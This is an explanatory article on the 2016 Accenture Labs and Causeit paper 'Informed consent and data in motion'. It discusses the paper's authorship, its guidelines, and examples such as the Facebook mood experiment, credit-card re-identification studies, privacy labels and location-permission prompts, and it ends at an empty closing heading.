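# Steven Tiell and the 2016 paper "Informed consent and data in motion"

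## What is the paper, and who wrote it?

"Informed consent and data in motion" is a 20-page paper on data ethics that Accenture Labs, the research arm of the consulting company Accenture, published in 2016. It is about how much a person's consent still means after companies have combined, shared and repurposed their data. Its advice is for executives, developers and marketing teams, and it ends with lists of things to do within 100 days and within a year. Causeit, a consulting firm, published a second edition and names two of its own people, MJ Petroni and Jessica Long, as the authors. Both editions have a Creative Commons licence, and Causeit's lets anyone copy and adapt the text if they give credit. The latest retrieval date in the references is 23 June 2016, so the authors were still working on the paper that summer.

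### Consent, and data that moves

Informed consent is agreement from a person who understands what data an organisation takes, who will have it, how they will use it and what harm could follow. The idea comes from medicine and from research on people. In 1947 the American judges who tried Nazi doctors at Nuremberg declared that a subject's voluntary consent is essential to any experiment, and that the subject must know and understand enough to make an enlightened decision. The Belmont Report of 1979, the basis of modern American research ethics, divides consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. A federal regulation, the Common Rule, now governs much of the research on people in the United States, and committees called institutional review boards decide whether a proposed study meets it.

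Most people know consent in a much weaker form, the end-user licence agreement, a contract they must accept on screen before a program will run. Petroni and Long use the example of Apple's iTunes agreement, which is so notorious that the artist R. Sikoryak made it into a graphic novel. Users scroll past the legal language and click "accept" because they want their music. The click may bind them legally, but it is poor evidence that they understood the terms.

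That difference was central to a much-criticised experiment. In 2014 researchers at Facebook and Cornell University reported that they had altered the news feeds of 689,003 people to find out whether the mood of the posts people read affected the mood of the posts they wrote. They found that it did, slightly. In *Perspectives on Big Data, Ethics, and Society* (2016), Metcalf, Keller and boyd point out that these users never directly agreed to take part. Facebook relied on the terms of service they had accepted when they signed up.

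"Data in motion", the other half of the title, is data that computer systems are moving, combining or transforming, often in several organisations at once. Data at rest stays in one place until someone retrieves it, like a paper file in a cabinet. Petroni and Long give the example of a social media feed. The stories in it depend on a constantly changing model of the user's tastes and other people's, and something the user does in a shop's app can also change the feed if the two accounts are connected. Security engineers use "in motion" more narrowly, for data crossing a network. Petroni and Long warn against picturing a file moving from one cabinet to another, because many systems may be working on the same data in different places at the same time.

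"Informed consent and data in motion" divides the handling of data into three stages. In disclosure, a person or a machine creates or records data. In manipulation, someone aggregates, transforms or analyses it, and in consumption a person or a machine acts on the result. Each stage can involve data at rest or data in motion, and each of the six combinations has its own guideline. Manipulation at rest, for instance, happens on local machines, where the owner can audit every change, while manipulation in motion may draw on several datasets or on automatic requests to other companies' software. The data discloser is the person, process or system that a piece of data comes from, so a thermostat can be one. Only people can consent, which is presumably why one of the guidelines is to respect disclosers "and the individuals behind the data".

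Accenture Labs' *Building digital trust*, the overview of the research project to which the paper belongs, divides the data supply chain more finely, into seven steps: acquire, store, aggregate, analyse, use, share or sell, and dispose. It includes questions for managers at each step. Before using data, they should ask whether any agreement made clear that this use was possible, and before disposing of it, whether the people concerned would be surprised to learn that it still exists. When an organisation acquires data, it should record the provenance, meaning where the data came from, under what consent, and what anyone has done to it since. Without that record, a later holder can hardly tell whether the data has been repurposed, that is, whether it now serves a purpose other than the one for which someone collected it.

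The supply-chain metaphor is weak in one respect, because a company that sells a dataset usually keeps a copy, unlike a manufacturer that ships a part. Every later buyer may also keep a copy after selling the data on, so if one company disposes of its copy, the others remain. Petroni and Long call the remedy distributed deletion, which means removing a person's data from every organisation that received it.

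### Tiell and the Accenture project

Steven Tiell is the first contact listed in Accenture's edition. In 2016 he was Senior Principal for Digital Ethics at Accenture Labs, and he had come to ethics from engineering and business. According to Constellation Research's short profile, *Steven Tiell*, he helped found a non-profit internet provider while at high school. He later worked on systems for the public safety division of Northrop Grumman, the defence company, and headed research and development at Premier Retail Networks.

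Before the 2016 papers, Tiell had made the business case for data ethics in *The case for data ethics*, an article for Accenture's *Outlook Journal*. He wrote that companies wanted more kinds of personal data, faster, while facing demands for fine control over its use. In his view, obeying privacy law was only a starting point, and companies that went further would earn trust. He expected the most successful of them to become "trust authorities" on whose platforms other companies would depend.

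Tiell's account of ethics in that article is thin. He says that a community's response to new influences becomes its shared ethics, and that people who follow the community's norms are moral. By that definition, an industry whose members all resold personal data freely could call itself moral, as long as the community included only the industry. Tiell says that standards rise over time, but he gives no reason why higher standards must favour the people whose data is involved. The 2016 guidelines fix this by putting those people first.

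Tiell also said that before ethics could pay, companies would need technical control over data on a large scale and a common vocabulary for data, for the points where someone has to make an ethical decision, and for the harms that may result. Much of the later project, the Data Ethics Research Initiative, was devoted to that vocabulary. Accenture's Technology Vision team launched the initiative, which brought Accenture Labs together with "over a dozen external organizations" to write guidance for businesses, government agencies and NGOs.

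The overview, *Building digital trust*, summarizes the results, and its notes cite six companion papers. They cover a taxonomy of impacts, principles for ethics codes, decisions along the supply chain, consent, data sharing, and algorithms that act on what they sense. The notes list the consent paper under what looks like a working title, "Informed consent/implications of doing no harm". The overview also reprints the consent paper's six guidelines for data at rest and in motion.

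The case for all this is commercial. Accenture Labs defines "digital trust" as general public confidence that a brand is competent, safe, open and honest in its digital dealings, and cites Accenture's own 2016 survey, in which 83 percent of executives called trust the cornerstone of the digital economy. That figure measures what potential clients believed. The overview's story about an unnamed dating app, presented as true, is a better argument. The app's developers were told to increase the time people spent in it. They found that engagement correlated strongly with ethnic and racial bias, and under pressure to improve the numbers, they released a matching algorithm that predicted and reinforced that bias, a harm that better security would not have prevented.

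### Who gets the credit

Accenture's edition lists five contacts: Tiell, Petroni and Long of Causeit, Scott L. David of the University of Washington, and Harrison Lynch of Accenture. Causeit's edition lists Petroni, whose job title is "Cyborg Anthropologist and CEO", and Long as authors and the other three as contributors.

The two lists are compatible. Accenture lists Tiell first, but as a contact who led the research, so his position is not evidence that he drafted the text. Causeit's edition separates authors from contributors, and although Causeit is describing its own staff's work, nothing in the Accenture credits contradicts it. Petroni and Long most likely wrote the paper within a programme that Tiell ran.

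Data & Society, a research institute in New York founded by the technology scholar danah boyd, appears in neither edition of the paper. People often link the two, though, and they are indirectly connected through the ethicist Jacob Metcalf. Metcalf came to data from environmental ethics and bioethics, and by 2018 he was running a consulting firm called Ethical Resolve. Fast Company's *Jacob Metcalf*, a page for conference speakers, describes him as a researcher at Data & Society and lists Accenture among his firm's clients. Stanford HAI's *Jacob Metcalf*, a later biography, also mentions both the institute and the firm.

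Metcalf worked for Accenture through Ethical Resolve. The overview lists "Jacob Metcalf, Ethical Resolve" among its contributors, along with Petroni, David, Lynch, Richard Bartley of Accenture and Aman Ahuja of The Data Guild. In the trade magazine *Baseline*, Tiell also introduces Metcalf as a founding partner of Ethical Resolve and thanks him for "input" on the project's principles for ethics codes.

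There is no known agreement between Accenture and Data & Society. The overview's contributor list covers only four of the dozen or more outside organisations, so the institute could in theory be among the rest. But a consultant's work for a client does not make his other employer a partner in it. On present evidence, Accenture and Causeit produced the paper.

### The twelve guidelines and the Council's white paper

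The principles on which Metcalf advised are twelve guidelines that a company can use to write its own code of data ethics. In shortened form they are:

1. Respect for the people behind the data has the highest priority.
2. Account for the downstream uses of datasets.
3. Past use of data and tools shapes the consequences of using them now, so keep the history auditable.
4. Match privacy and security safeguards to people's expectations.
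5. Follow the law, and treat it as a minimum.
6. Be wary of collecting data just to have more.
7. Data can exclude people as well as include them.
8. Explain methods of analysis and marketing to data disclosers as far as possible.
9. Be accurate about professional qualifications and their limits.
10. Design for transparency, configurability, accountability and auditability.
11. Put products and research through internal, and perhaps external, ethical review.
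12. Keep governance robust, familiar to the whole team and under regular review.

Several of these closely resemble *Perspectives on Big Data, Ethics, and Society*, a white paper Metcalf wrote with Emily Keller and boyd for the Council for Big Data, Ethics, and Society. The Council began in 2014, with funding from the US National Science Foundation, to bring philosophers, lawyers and social scientists into the debate on large-scale data analysis. Its directors were boyd, Geoffrey Bowker, Kate Crawford and Helen Nissenbaum, and Metcalf was its post-doctoral researcher. The tie to Data & Society is clear here because the institute hosts the Council's website and the white paper lists boyd's affiliations as the institute and Microsoft Research.

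The second guideline is the closest match. Under it, professionals should use data in ways that fit the intentions and understanding of whoever disclosed it. Its stated reason is that regulations often classify datasets as public, private or proprietary, although "what is done with datasets is ultimately more consequential" for the people in them. Metcalf and colleagues make the same argument against the Common Rule, which exempted research on public datasets from review on the assumption that such data could do little further harm. They reply that someone can merge several harmless-looking datasets into a revealing portrait of a person, so whether a dataset is public is "of much less consequence than what is done ...".

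The white paper and the guidelines also share wording. "Power and peril" occurs three times in the white paper and again in the sixth guideline, in both documents about data that can serve purposes nobody foresaw. The white paper calls the tools for regulating research ethics "miscalibrated", and the fifth guideline uses the same word for existing regulations.

The dates suggest that the Council was the earlier source. Metcalf's letter to the US government on the Common Rule, in which the Council objected to exempting research on the grounds that its dataset is public, existed by 11 January 2016, while the overview cites a web article retrieved on 1 June 2016. Metcalf advised on the guidelines, so he probably brought the argument about downstream use with him. He still held that view in 2018, when he told Kampfe in *On Data Ethics* that who owns a person's data is "almost inconsequential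 compared to who processes it". But it is unclear how much of the overlap is influence, because neither document cites the other and "input" could mean anything from a full draft to comments on somebody else's.

Other parallels come from older or more widely shared ideas. According to the third guideline, there is no such thing as raw data. The white paper credits this idea to Bowker, who published it in 2005, and by 2013 it was the title of a book. Several legal scholars, whom the white paper cites, had already proposed internal and external ethics boards for companies. Tiell had written in his *Outlook* article that legal compliance alone was insufficient, so Metcalf may have contributed little more than an adjective to the fifth guideline.

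The evidence linking "Informed consent and data in motion" to Metcalf, the Council or Data & Society is even weaker. Causeit's edition cites none of them in its 23 references. The only link is a line in the 100-day plan that recommends the twelve guidelines to companies drafting a code.

Metcalf and colleagues wrote for regulators, funders and universities, and doubted that voluntary review in industry would be easy to enforce, while Accenture offered its guidelines to companies as a voluntary way to win trust. They also differ somewhat on consent. According to Accenture's eighth guideline, openness when data is collected can reduce the larger risks that arise later, as the data moves. Metcalf and colleagues call consent "front-loaded" because people give it before the research starts, and they conclude that it cannot adequately cover what may happen to the data afterwards.

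## Why does consent given once fail when data is reused and shared?

Petroni and Long reach their doubts about the "accept" button in five steps:

1. Consent is informed only if people know how others will use their data and what harm could follow.
2. When data is in motion, several organisations may be transforming it at the same time.
3. Nobody can foresee all the later uses of the data.
4. Even the designers of these systems cannot see the whole of them.
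5. Consent therefore has no clear endpoint, and a legally valid click on "accept" may still be uninformed.

A single consent must fall short even when a company is honest, because nobody has yet thought of some later uses of the data, so no notice can describe them. When a company knows how it will use the data but explains it badly or not at all, a better notice would help, so these cases don't show that a single consent must fall short.

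Step 1 is open to challenge. Patients agree to surgery without knowing how it will turn out. If they can accept a risk they know only in outline, perhaps people can accept uses of their data that they know only in outline. Biobanks, which store blood samples and health records for future research, depend on that kind of agreement.

### A ride-sharing app and a fitness company

One of the examples is a ride-sharing app that tracks people's location when they are not using it. Riders have good reason to disclose their location so the driver can find them, but few would expect the app to keep recording it after the ride. At the manipulation stage, the company could work out a rider's home address from where the phone is overnight, and regular stops might reveal a workplace or a clinic. At the consumption stage, the company could use the results to forecast demand, or a partner could use them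 to choose advertisements. Consent fails here at the first stage because the company does not tell riders that its app tracks them between rides, although it knows this and could tell them.

The other example comes from the project overview, in which Accenture Labs imagine a fitness company that partners with an insurer and shares its customers' data. The customers disclosed the data so that the company could tailor its fitness offers, and their consent to that use may have been valid. The partners then combine the fitness data with insurance records, and the insurer acts on the result, perhaps by deciding whom to offer a policy. If no one was considering the partnership when the customers signed up, the company could not have told them about it.

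This example fits the argument much better, but it also shows a limit. By the time the two companies sign their agreement, they know what they plan to do and the fitness company knows who its customers are, so it can ask them to consent to the new use. In its guideline for stored data, Causeit similarly writes that combining data from several sources often creates a new context, and that the companies responsible should make a real effort to renew consent for it.

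### The Facebook experiment

Petroni and Long also discuss Facebook's experiment on its users' moods. Their description contains mistakes, but the controversy was real. Verma (2014), as editor-in-chief of *PNAS*, which had published the study, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook's methods "may have involved practices that were not fully consistent" with informed consent and the chance to opt out.

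Kramer, Guillory and Hancock ran two parallel experiments. In one, they reduced the number of positive posts that people saw from their friends, and in the other, the number of negative posts. Each time someone viewed their news feed, each post of the relevant kind had a 10 to 90 percent chance of being left out. Control groups lost a similar proportion of posts at random. Each condition had about 155,000 participants, and software counted the emotional words in what they wrote. When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04. Seeing fewer negative posts had the opposite effect. PBS reported the result as about one fewer emotional word per thousand. The effect sizes ranged from 0.001 to 0.02 standard deviations, while researchers conventionally call 0.2 small.

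Petroni and Long call the study "longitudinal", a term for research that follows people over a long period, but the study lasted one week, from 11 to 18 January 2012. The word may have come from the article's opening lines, which mention someone else's 20-year study of moods.

Their account of the ethics review is also wrong. Cornell's institutional review board decided that the project fell outside its programme because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. According to Cornell's statement, reproduced in *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review*, Hancock had access only to results, and the Cornell researchers' part was limited to initial discussions, analysis and writing. This is hard to reconcile with the published article, which credits all three authors with designing the research. Susan Fiske, who edited the article, told Retraction Watch that the data presumably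 existed before the authors applied to the board. If so, even a full review would have come too late for the people in the experiment. Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the Common Rule.

The article says that users gave informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy. But the September 2011 version did not mention research, testing or analysis, according to *Consumer Cases*, a page by the American privacy group EPIC. Facebook changed the policy only in May 2012, four months after the experiment. In The Independent's *Facebook added 'research' clause to user agreement 4 months after experiments began*, Facebook replied that it had always asked permission to use people's information to "provide and enhance" its services, and that companies do this whether or not their policies contain the word "research".

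The Facebook case is strong evidence that people can accept terms of service without being informed. It is weaker evidence about data in motion, since one company collected the data, changed the feed and ran the analysis. Facebook also knew what it planned to do and could have asked a sample of users to take part. An invitation might have made people monitor their own moods, spoiling the measurement. But researchers who study deception routinely face that problem, and review boards exist partly to decide when it justifies withholding information from participants.

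### Does removing names remove the need for consent?

Accenture Labs argue that consent still matters after a company removes the names from a dataset, and call anonymity "a myth" in large enough datasets. The best-known evidence from the period is *Unique in the shopping mall* (de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues, 2015), which studied three months of credit card records for 1.1 million people in 10,000 shops. The records contained no names or account numbers, only the shop, day and price of each purchase.

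The researchers measured how often a few known purchases were enough to single out one person in the data. Suppose someone knows that Scott went to a certain bakery on 23 September and a certain restaurant on 24 September. If only one person in the data did both, that record must be Scott's, and it also lists everything else he bought. Knowing the shop and day of four random purchases was enough to single out 90 percent of people. Knowing the approximate prices as well raised the risk by 22 percent on average. When the researchers blurred the data by grouping shops into clusters of 350 and dates into 15-day windows, four purchases with approximate prices were enough to single out fewer than 15 percent of people, but ten were enough for more than 80 percent.

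Sánchez, Martínez and Domingo-Ferrer (2015), in *How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization*, objected that someone who is unique in a sample may not be unique in the population. The 1.1 million cardholders were probably only part of their country's population, so somebody outside the data might have made the same four purchases as Scott. An article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, uses a simulation of 22 million people to show that 90 percent of a sample of 1.1 million can be unique even when fewer than 1 percent of the population is. If everyone had made the same purchases as exactly two other people, nobody would be unique in the population, but a 5 percent sample would leave out both of a person's doubles about 90 percent of the time (0.95 × 0.95).

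The objection is correct, but uncertainty about a match offers less protection than it seems to. Even in that extreme case, someone who found a match would be right one time in three, and an attacker who already knows that Scott is in the dataset can ignore everyone outside it. In *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (2019), Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye built a statistical model that estimates from a partial dataset how likely a match is to be right. They applied it to William Weld, a governor of Massachusetts whose medical records the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney had identified from his postcode, date of birth and sex. They put the chance that Sweeney had the right man at 77 percent. Adding his number of children would have raised it to 99.8 percent. The model predicts that 15 demographic attributes would make 99.98 percent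 of people in Massachusetts unique.

Sánchez and colleagues also pointed out that a unique record has no name attached until someone links it to a source with names. The credit card study measured how exposed people were but did not name anyone. To show that anonymisation can work, Sánchez's group used nearly four million Californian hospital records, because de Montjoye's group could not share the card data. De Montjoye and Pentland (2016) replied in *Response to Comment on "Unique in the shopping mall"* that such data is nothing like modern datasets with many details about each person, on which these anonymisation methods fail.

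That reply suggests a correction to Accenture Labs. A dataset becomes harder to anonymise as it gains details about each person, while adding more people makes each one harder to single out. This still supports Petroni and Long, because combining datasets adds details. Linking data to people has also become easier. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents could correctly name the people behind 67 percent of 338 online profiles from which the researchers had removed direct identifiers, though these profiles were easier to identify than most.

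### What the Schrems ruling required

Petroni and Long wrongly say that the European Union required companies to keep European users' data on servers in the EU. The EU's Court of Justice imposed no such requirement in the relevant ruling, *Schrems*, which it issued in October 2015. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, had complained that Facebook's Irish subsidiary was sending his data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could access it. The court struck down Safe Harbour, an arrangement that let American companies receive European data if they promised to follow certain privacy principles. Companies could still transfer data on other legal grounds, such as standard contract clauses approved by the European Commission. In July 2016 the Commission adopted a replacement for Safe Harbour, called Privacy Shield.

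The actual ruling in Schrems's case would have supported the paper's argument better. Schrems had accepted Facebook's terms like any other user, and he could hardly have known from them which government agencies might later read his data.

### Asking about uses that nobody can foresee

Petroni and Long advise companies to state "intended and potential future uses" when they collect data. Nobody can foresee all of those uses, but the advice makes sense if "potential" means uses that the company already considers possible. For example, a fitness company that is talking to insurers can say so. The list will always be incomplete, though, and companies are tempted to fill the gap with a phrase such as "to improve our services", which tells people almost nothing because it permits almost any use.

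Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014) had already described this problem in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*. In what they call the transparency paradox, a notice simple enough to understand leaves out the details that matter, while one that includes them all confuses even experts. They also argue that advance notice is impossible for big data, because the new products and services come from uses that nobody has anticipated.

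Renewing consent over time removes much of the contradiction. A company can describe what it knows at the start, then ask again once it has a new use in mind and can describe it. Medical researchers have developed several versions of this. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* describes dynamic consent, in which people make choices on an online platform as new uses come up, and meta-consent, in which they decide in advance which kinds of use need a fresh request. Either would have worked for the fitness company, but they help little once the data has reached a buyer who does not know whom to ask. Each extra request also makes people more likely to click without reading.

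Renewing consent, even perfectly, would not solve the problem that Barocas and Nissenbaum call the tyranny of the minority. In their example, the American retailer Target studied the purchases of customers who had signed up to its baby shower registry. Its analysts learned from these few women which shopping habits go with pregnancy, then looked for the same habits in other customers' records. A woman who had never told Target that she was pregnant could still end up on its list of customers likely to be pregnant. Her refusal to disclose the pregnancy protected her less as the company learned more from the women who disclosed theirs. The five-step argument doesn't address this problem, because it covers only what disclosers know about the future of their own data.

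Andreotta, Kirkham and Rizzi, writing in the journal *AI & Society*, compare big data with medical research and find three problems for informed consent. *Are Treatment Services Ready for the Use of Big Data Analytics*, an article on opioid addiction, turns them into questions a patient might ask: how does it work, how will my data be used, and do I have a choice? Petroni and Long's argument is mostly about the second. More information can't solve the third problem, because people who fully understand the terms may still have no reasonable alternative to accepting them. Under the Belmont Report, that would count as a failure of voluntariness.

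### The case for broad consent

Biobanks provide the best defence of asking for consent only once. UK Biobank recruited half a million people between 2006 and 2010 and asked them to agree to health-related research in general, because nobody could list the studies scientists would propose over the following decades. The revised Common Rule in the United States also allows this approach, called broad consent, for identifiable data and samples that researchers keep for later studies.

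Mats Hansson and colleagues defended broad consent in *The Lancet Oncology* in 2006. They argued that people who want to support future research are exercising their autonomy, and that a rule against broad consent would override their choice. Their conditions were that the biobank handle personal information safely, that donors be able to withdraw, and that an ethics board approve each new study. Another argument is practical, since contacting half a million people before every study would be expensive, and losing those who didn't answer could bias the results.

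Critics reply that the broader the consent, the less informed it is, and that donors to a biobank are really trusting an institution. This seems right, but donors can still understand the biobank's purpose and the rules it must follow, which may matter more to them than the title of any particular study. So step 1 of Petroni and Long's argument is too strict if it requires knowledge of every use.

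The defence does not carry over easily to companies. Barocas and Nissenbaum note that in medicine people sign after reviewers have considered whether the research is worth the risk, whereas online the click is often the only safeguard. When Facebook claimed it had permission to "enhance" its services, it was effectively claiming broad consent without a defined purpose or an independent board. The limits of consent can be disputed at biobanks too. In 2023 *The Observer* reported that UK Biobank had given companies in the insurance sector access to data, despite earlier assurances about insurers. UK Biobank replied that the data did not identify anyone and that the projects were health research, to which participants had consented.

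## What did the paper advise, and does the advice work?

Petroni and Long's advice begins with the six guidelines for data at rest and data in motion.

| Stage | Data at rest | Data in motion |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Find out what people originally agreed to, and respect it. Renew consent when combining sources. | Collect the minimum. Avoid identifying details and metadata where possible. Preserve provenance. |
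| Manipulation | Work in a secure environment and keep every change auditable. | Encrypt data between networks. Share little and anonymise it. Destroy temporary databases that combine sources. |
| Consumption | Consider how comfortable disclosers would be with the use. Get consent for each application. | Do the same, encrypt the data, and remember that nobody controls a stream after broadcasting it. |

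Much of this is ordinary good security practice, but one cell contains a conflict. Provenance is itself metadata, and a record of who consented to what identifies people, but without that record a company cannot act when someone withdraws consent. Keeping the consent records under code numbers in a separate system would help, although somebody would still hold the key linking the numbers to people.

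The guideline on consuming data at rest asks for "consent, preferably informed consent". A company could collect clicks on "accept" and still claim to follow this guideline, which is a large concession in a paper whose main argument is that such clicks may be uninformed.

### Personas, notices and labels

Designers often write personas, short descriptions of imaginary but typical users, to keep different people's needs in mind. Petroni and Long want personas for devices as well as people. They warn that someone who reads a number off a sensor tends to accept it without question and forget the device and algorithms that produced it.

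A persona can only be as accurate as its author's knowledge of the people it represents. For *The Limits to Digital Consent*, Diehm, Smith and colleagues (2021) interviewed a community researcher who complained that studies treat "undocumented" immigrants as one group. People without papers, people waiting for papers and people with undocumented relatives face different risks, and a design team that used one persona for all of them would probably miss some of those risks.

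Petroni and Long recommend simpler language in notices and cite work at Carnegie Mellon University on privacy "nutrition labels", standard summaries modelled on food labels. In 2010 Patrick Kelley and colleagues tested the labels online with 764 people, comparing three standardised formats (a full table, a shorter table and a short text) with ordinary privacy policies and with layered policies, which put a summary in front of the full text. People found information faster and more accurately in the standardised formats, and enjoyed reading them more.

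That was an improvement on an earlier online study of 749 people, in which participants could not reliably understand companies' practices from layered policies, bulleted reports or ordinary text. But understanding what could follow from a fact takes more than finding it in a table. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Read the Label*, the laboratory had not yet tested whether the labels affected people's decisions to use a site.

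The experiment also assumed that the labels were true. Apple added privacy labels to its App Store in 2020 and Google followed in 2022, and both rely on developers to fill them in. *Do Android App Developers Accurately Report Collection of Privacy-Related Data?* (2024) examined the labels of 70 Android apps. In 37 percent of cases, developers stated on the label that the app did not share data with third parties, although its privacy policy indicated that it did. The researchers also classed 13 percent of labels as under-reporting because they listed no data or only one type. This test is rough, since it also flagged Signal, an encrypted messenger that collects very little data.

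Larger comparisons had similar results. *PrivPRISM* (2026) cites a study of more than 100,000 apps available for both iPhones and Android phones. It found that 60 percent had inconsistent labels in the two stores, though some of those apps may behave differently on each system. In *Enabling Multilingual Privacy Policy Audits* (2026), which covers 2,047 Spanish apps, developers tended to list more kinds of data in their privacy policies than in their labels. The labels may still be accurate, because a policy may also cover a company's website or products it hasn't launched.

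Watching what an app sends is more reliable. *AVP-Inspect* (2026) did this for apps on Apple's Vision Pro headset and found that some collected data that their labels left out, while others collected data that their labels expressly denied collecting. False denials were much more common for data gathered through other companies' ready-made components than for data that developers gathered themselves. The researchers infer that developers generally know what their own code does but may not understand what the components do. If so, an honest developer can publish a false label, which supports Petroni and Long's claim that even designers cannot see the whole of these systems. Developers also misunderstand the terms on the forms, according to an interview study cited in *Disclosure Divergence* (2026).

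### Relying on someone else to check

Few users could do that kind of testing themselves. Petroni and Long propose a "proxy of trust", which is a third party, standard or technology that people rely on because they cannot check everyone who uses their data. They describe five kinds: a trusted party, vetting, a trusted core, standards, and embedded technology. They also suggest that companies that share computing systems, and already have agreements on security and uptime, should add standards for treating users' data ethically.

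App stores are a familiar example of vetting, but the inaccurate labels show its limits. A store checks an app for some problems and relies on the developer for the privacy information, yet people may assume that the store has checked everything on the app's page.

Embedded technology can also make data harder to delete. Accenture Labs praises Everledger, which records the certification and sales history of diamonds on a blockchain, as "trusted by design" because nobody can alter the record. This suits diamonds, but a permanent record of people's data would make distributed deletion impossible. A blockchain could hold proof of consent while the data was kept somewhere it could be erased, but even the proof might reveal, for example, that a person had once been a clinic's patient.

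### Asking again, and asking too often

Petroni and Long also want companies to review consent over time, and they praise Apple for reminding people that apps are using their location. Apple went further in iOS 13, the iPhone software it released in September 2019. The software periodically showed people which apps were tracking them in the background, with a map of the recorded places and an option to limit tracking to times when they were using the app. A rider would now learn from these alerts if a ride-sharing app was tracking them between rides.

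The effect seems to have been large. MarTech's *There’s been a nearly 70% decline in always-on location data* bases that figure on two billion background location events from September and October 2019, all from one British app publisher. In MacRumors' *New Figures Suggest Apple's Location Privacy Controls in iOS 13 Are Working* (2020), an executive at Location Sciences, which supplied the figures, attributes the fall to the new options. The head of Teemo, another location company, said that the share of people allowing background tracking had dropped from nearly 100 percent to often under 50 percent in three years.

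These are industry figures with no control group. iOS 13 also removed "always allow" from the first request an app could make, so the reminders may not be the only cause. Refusing did not end the tracking. PhoneArena's *New feature has dropped the collection of iOS users' location data* adds that marketers were turning to IP addresses, which give a rougher location and can't be blocked by most users.

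The information in a prompt also matters. In an experiment reported in *Keeping Context In Mind* (2017), participants saw screenshots of apps with a location feature in the middle and an advertisement at the bottom, and 79.2 percent granted access to their location. When the researchers told them that the request came from the advertisement, 73.9 percent of those people changed their minds, leaving about a fifth of all participants still willing. Participants lost nothing by refusing, so the change might be smaller in real life, but the result suggests that many had misunderstood what they were agreeing to.

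Phones now have more of these controls. According to *I'm not for sale* (2025), iPhone users can give an app only their approximate location, while Android apps must request background access separately and lose permissions they don't use. Withdrawing unused permissions automatically helps because it doesn't require anyone's attention.

People have little attention to spare for consent requests, as cookie banners show. *Senseful Consense* (2026) cites a 2024 survey of about 1,000 internet users in which 76 percent found the banners annoying. It also cites a study of the 500 most popular German websites, which found that 86 percent of the sites with a "reject" option used visual cues to steer visitors towards accepting. Research reviewed in *Nobody should control the end user* (2025) links privacy fatigue to automatic acceptance, although one of the studies found that people engage more thoughtfully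 when they have a meaningful choice.

The design of a consent request can affect people's answers as much as its content. *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025) reports two experiments. In the second, the design nudged people towards refusing, and agreement fell to 53.2 percent, far below the level in the first. More than a third of participants in the second experiment gave different answers under different designs. In both experiments, people reported more control over their data when the design made one option harder to choose. So a company that tested its consent screens by asking customers how much control they felt could end up with the more manipulative design.

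In their plans, Petroni and Long say that customers should be able to revisit their agreements, but don't specify how often to ask them. The location studies suggest asking when something changes, such as a new recipient or a new purpose, and saying who wants the data. If asked to reconfirm everything each month, customers would probably click without thinking, as they do with cookie banners.

### Finding harm and deleting data

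Petroni and Long tell companies to keep looking for harm after launch, since some will escape any consent process. They suggest interviewing people who were harmed and tracing data through servers to find where someone processed it against the user's intentions. They also suggest software that detects upset users. In their example, someone on a social network uploads a photograph of another user and tags them in it. If the tagged person reacts badly or starts getting hostile messages, the software alerts a moderator, and the person gets a chance to remove the tag. Developers also learn of the case so they can plan for it in the next version.

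This remedy raises its own consent problem, because the network must analyse many people's messages for mood to find the few who are upset. Facebook's experiment, which Petroni and Long discuss as a warning, used the same kind of analysis. The purpose here is kinder, but users are no more likely to expect it. The paper contains a possible answer in its discussion of whether Google should tell people when their searches suggest cancer. Most of the experts a journalist had asked favoured letting people opt in to such alerts. A network could make mood monitoring opt-in too, though people who send hostile messages would have little reason to accept.

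When people withdraw consent, the withdrawal should apply to data they have already shared as well as data they share later. Petroni and Long add that companies should plan for distributed deletion, which requires a record of every recipient, contracts that oblige each one to delete the data and pass the request on, and a way to confirm that they did. The paper concedes that most organisations cannot yet track data well enough even to discover harm.

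European law now requires part of this. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, a company that erases someone's data must tell each recipient, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The exception matters most for data in motion. A recipient that has merged the data with other records may no longer know whose it was, and erasing the data is even harder if the recipient has trained an AI model on it.

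Petroni and Long also want every employee to have some data literacy. Staff should learn what happens to data after it leaves their control, and why a company that depends on other companies' software can never finish mapping its own systems. For situations that no rule covers, they borrow the military idea of doctrine, guidance that lets people improvise in line with a larger strategy. Training may be the easiest part of the programme to carry out, though it may also be the hardest to show results for. Diehm and colleagues warn that training in digital ethics often fails to change an organisation's culture.

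### Rules for partners and plans for managers

For companies that exchange data, Accenture Labs add ten rules, here partly reworded:

1. Partners need ongoing collaboration and mutual accountability.
2. Use one standard process for contracts, but judge each contract and dataset separately.
3. Agree on how partners will review ethical questions together.
4. Be mutually accountable for interpretive resources.
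5. Sharing as much as possible is not always advisable.
6. Identify the risks of sharing within the sharing agreement.
7. Repurposed data needs special attention.
8. Where principles or regulations are unclear, emphasise process and transparency.
9. Published research needs additional attention.
10. Treat trust as a networked phenomenon.

"Interpretive resources" presumably means whatever a partner needs to make sense of a dataset, such as its documentation. The sixth and seventh rules would have helped most in the fitness case, because the two companies would have had to write down what could go wrong when the insurer used exercise data. None of the ten rules is about the people who disclosed the data, although the surrounding text excludes sharing it without their consent.

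Petroni and Long's own plans have eight steps for the first 100 days and seven for the first year. Several involve drafting a code of ethics and training staff to follow it. Others would do more to change how a company works. Within 100 days, the company should chart who supplies, stores, anonymises, accesses and transforms its customers' data. It needs that chart to renew customers' consent or delete their data. It should also list the harms that mishandling the data could cause, and find the confusing passages in its consent agreements.

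Within a year, the company should start putting its code into agreements with partners, and search customer complaints and call-centre records for signs of harm. It should also bring its uses of data into line with customers' reasons for sharing it. This last step is the most demanding in either plan, because an honest comparison would sometimes require the company to end a profitable use. The plans are softer elsewhere. Companies need only "consider" publishing their reports of harm, and neither plan includes a step for building distributed deletion.

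### Should consent carry this much weight?

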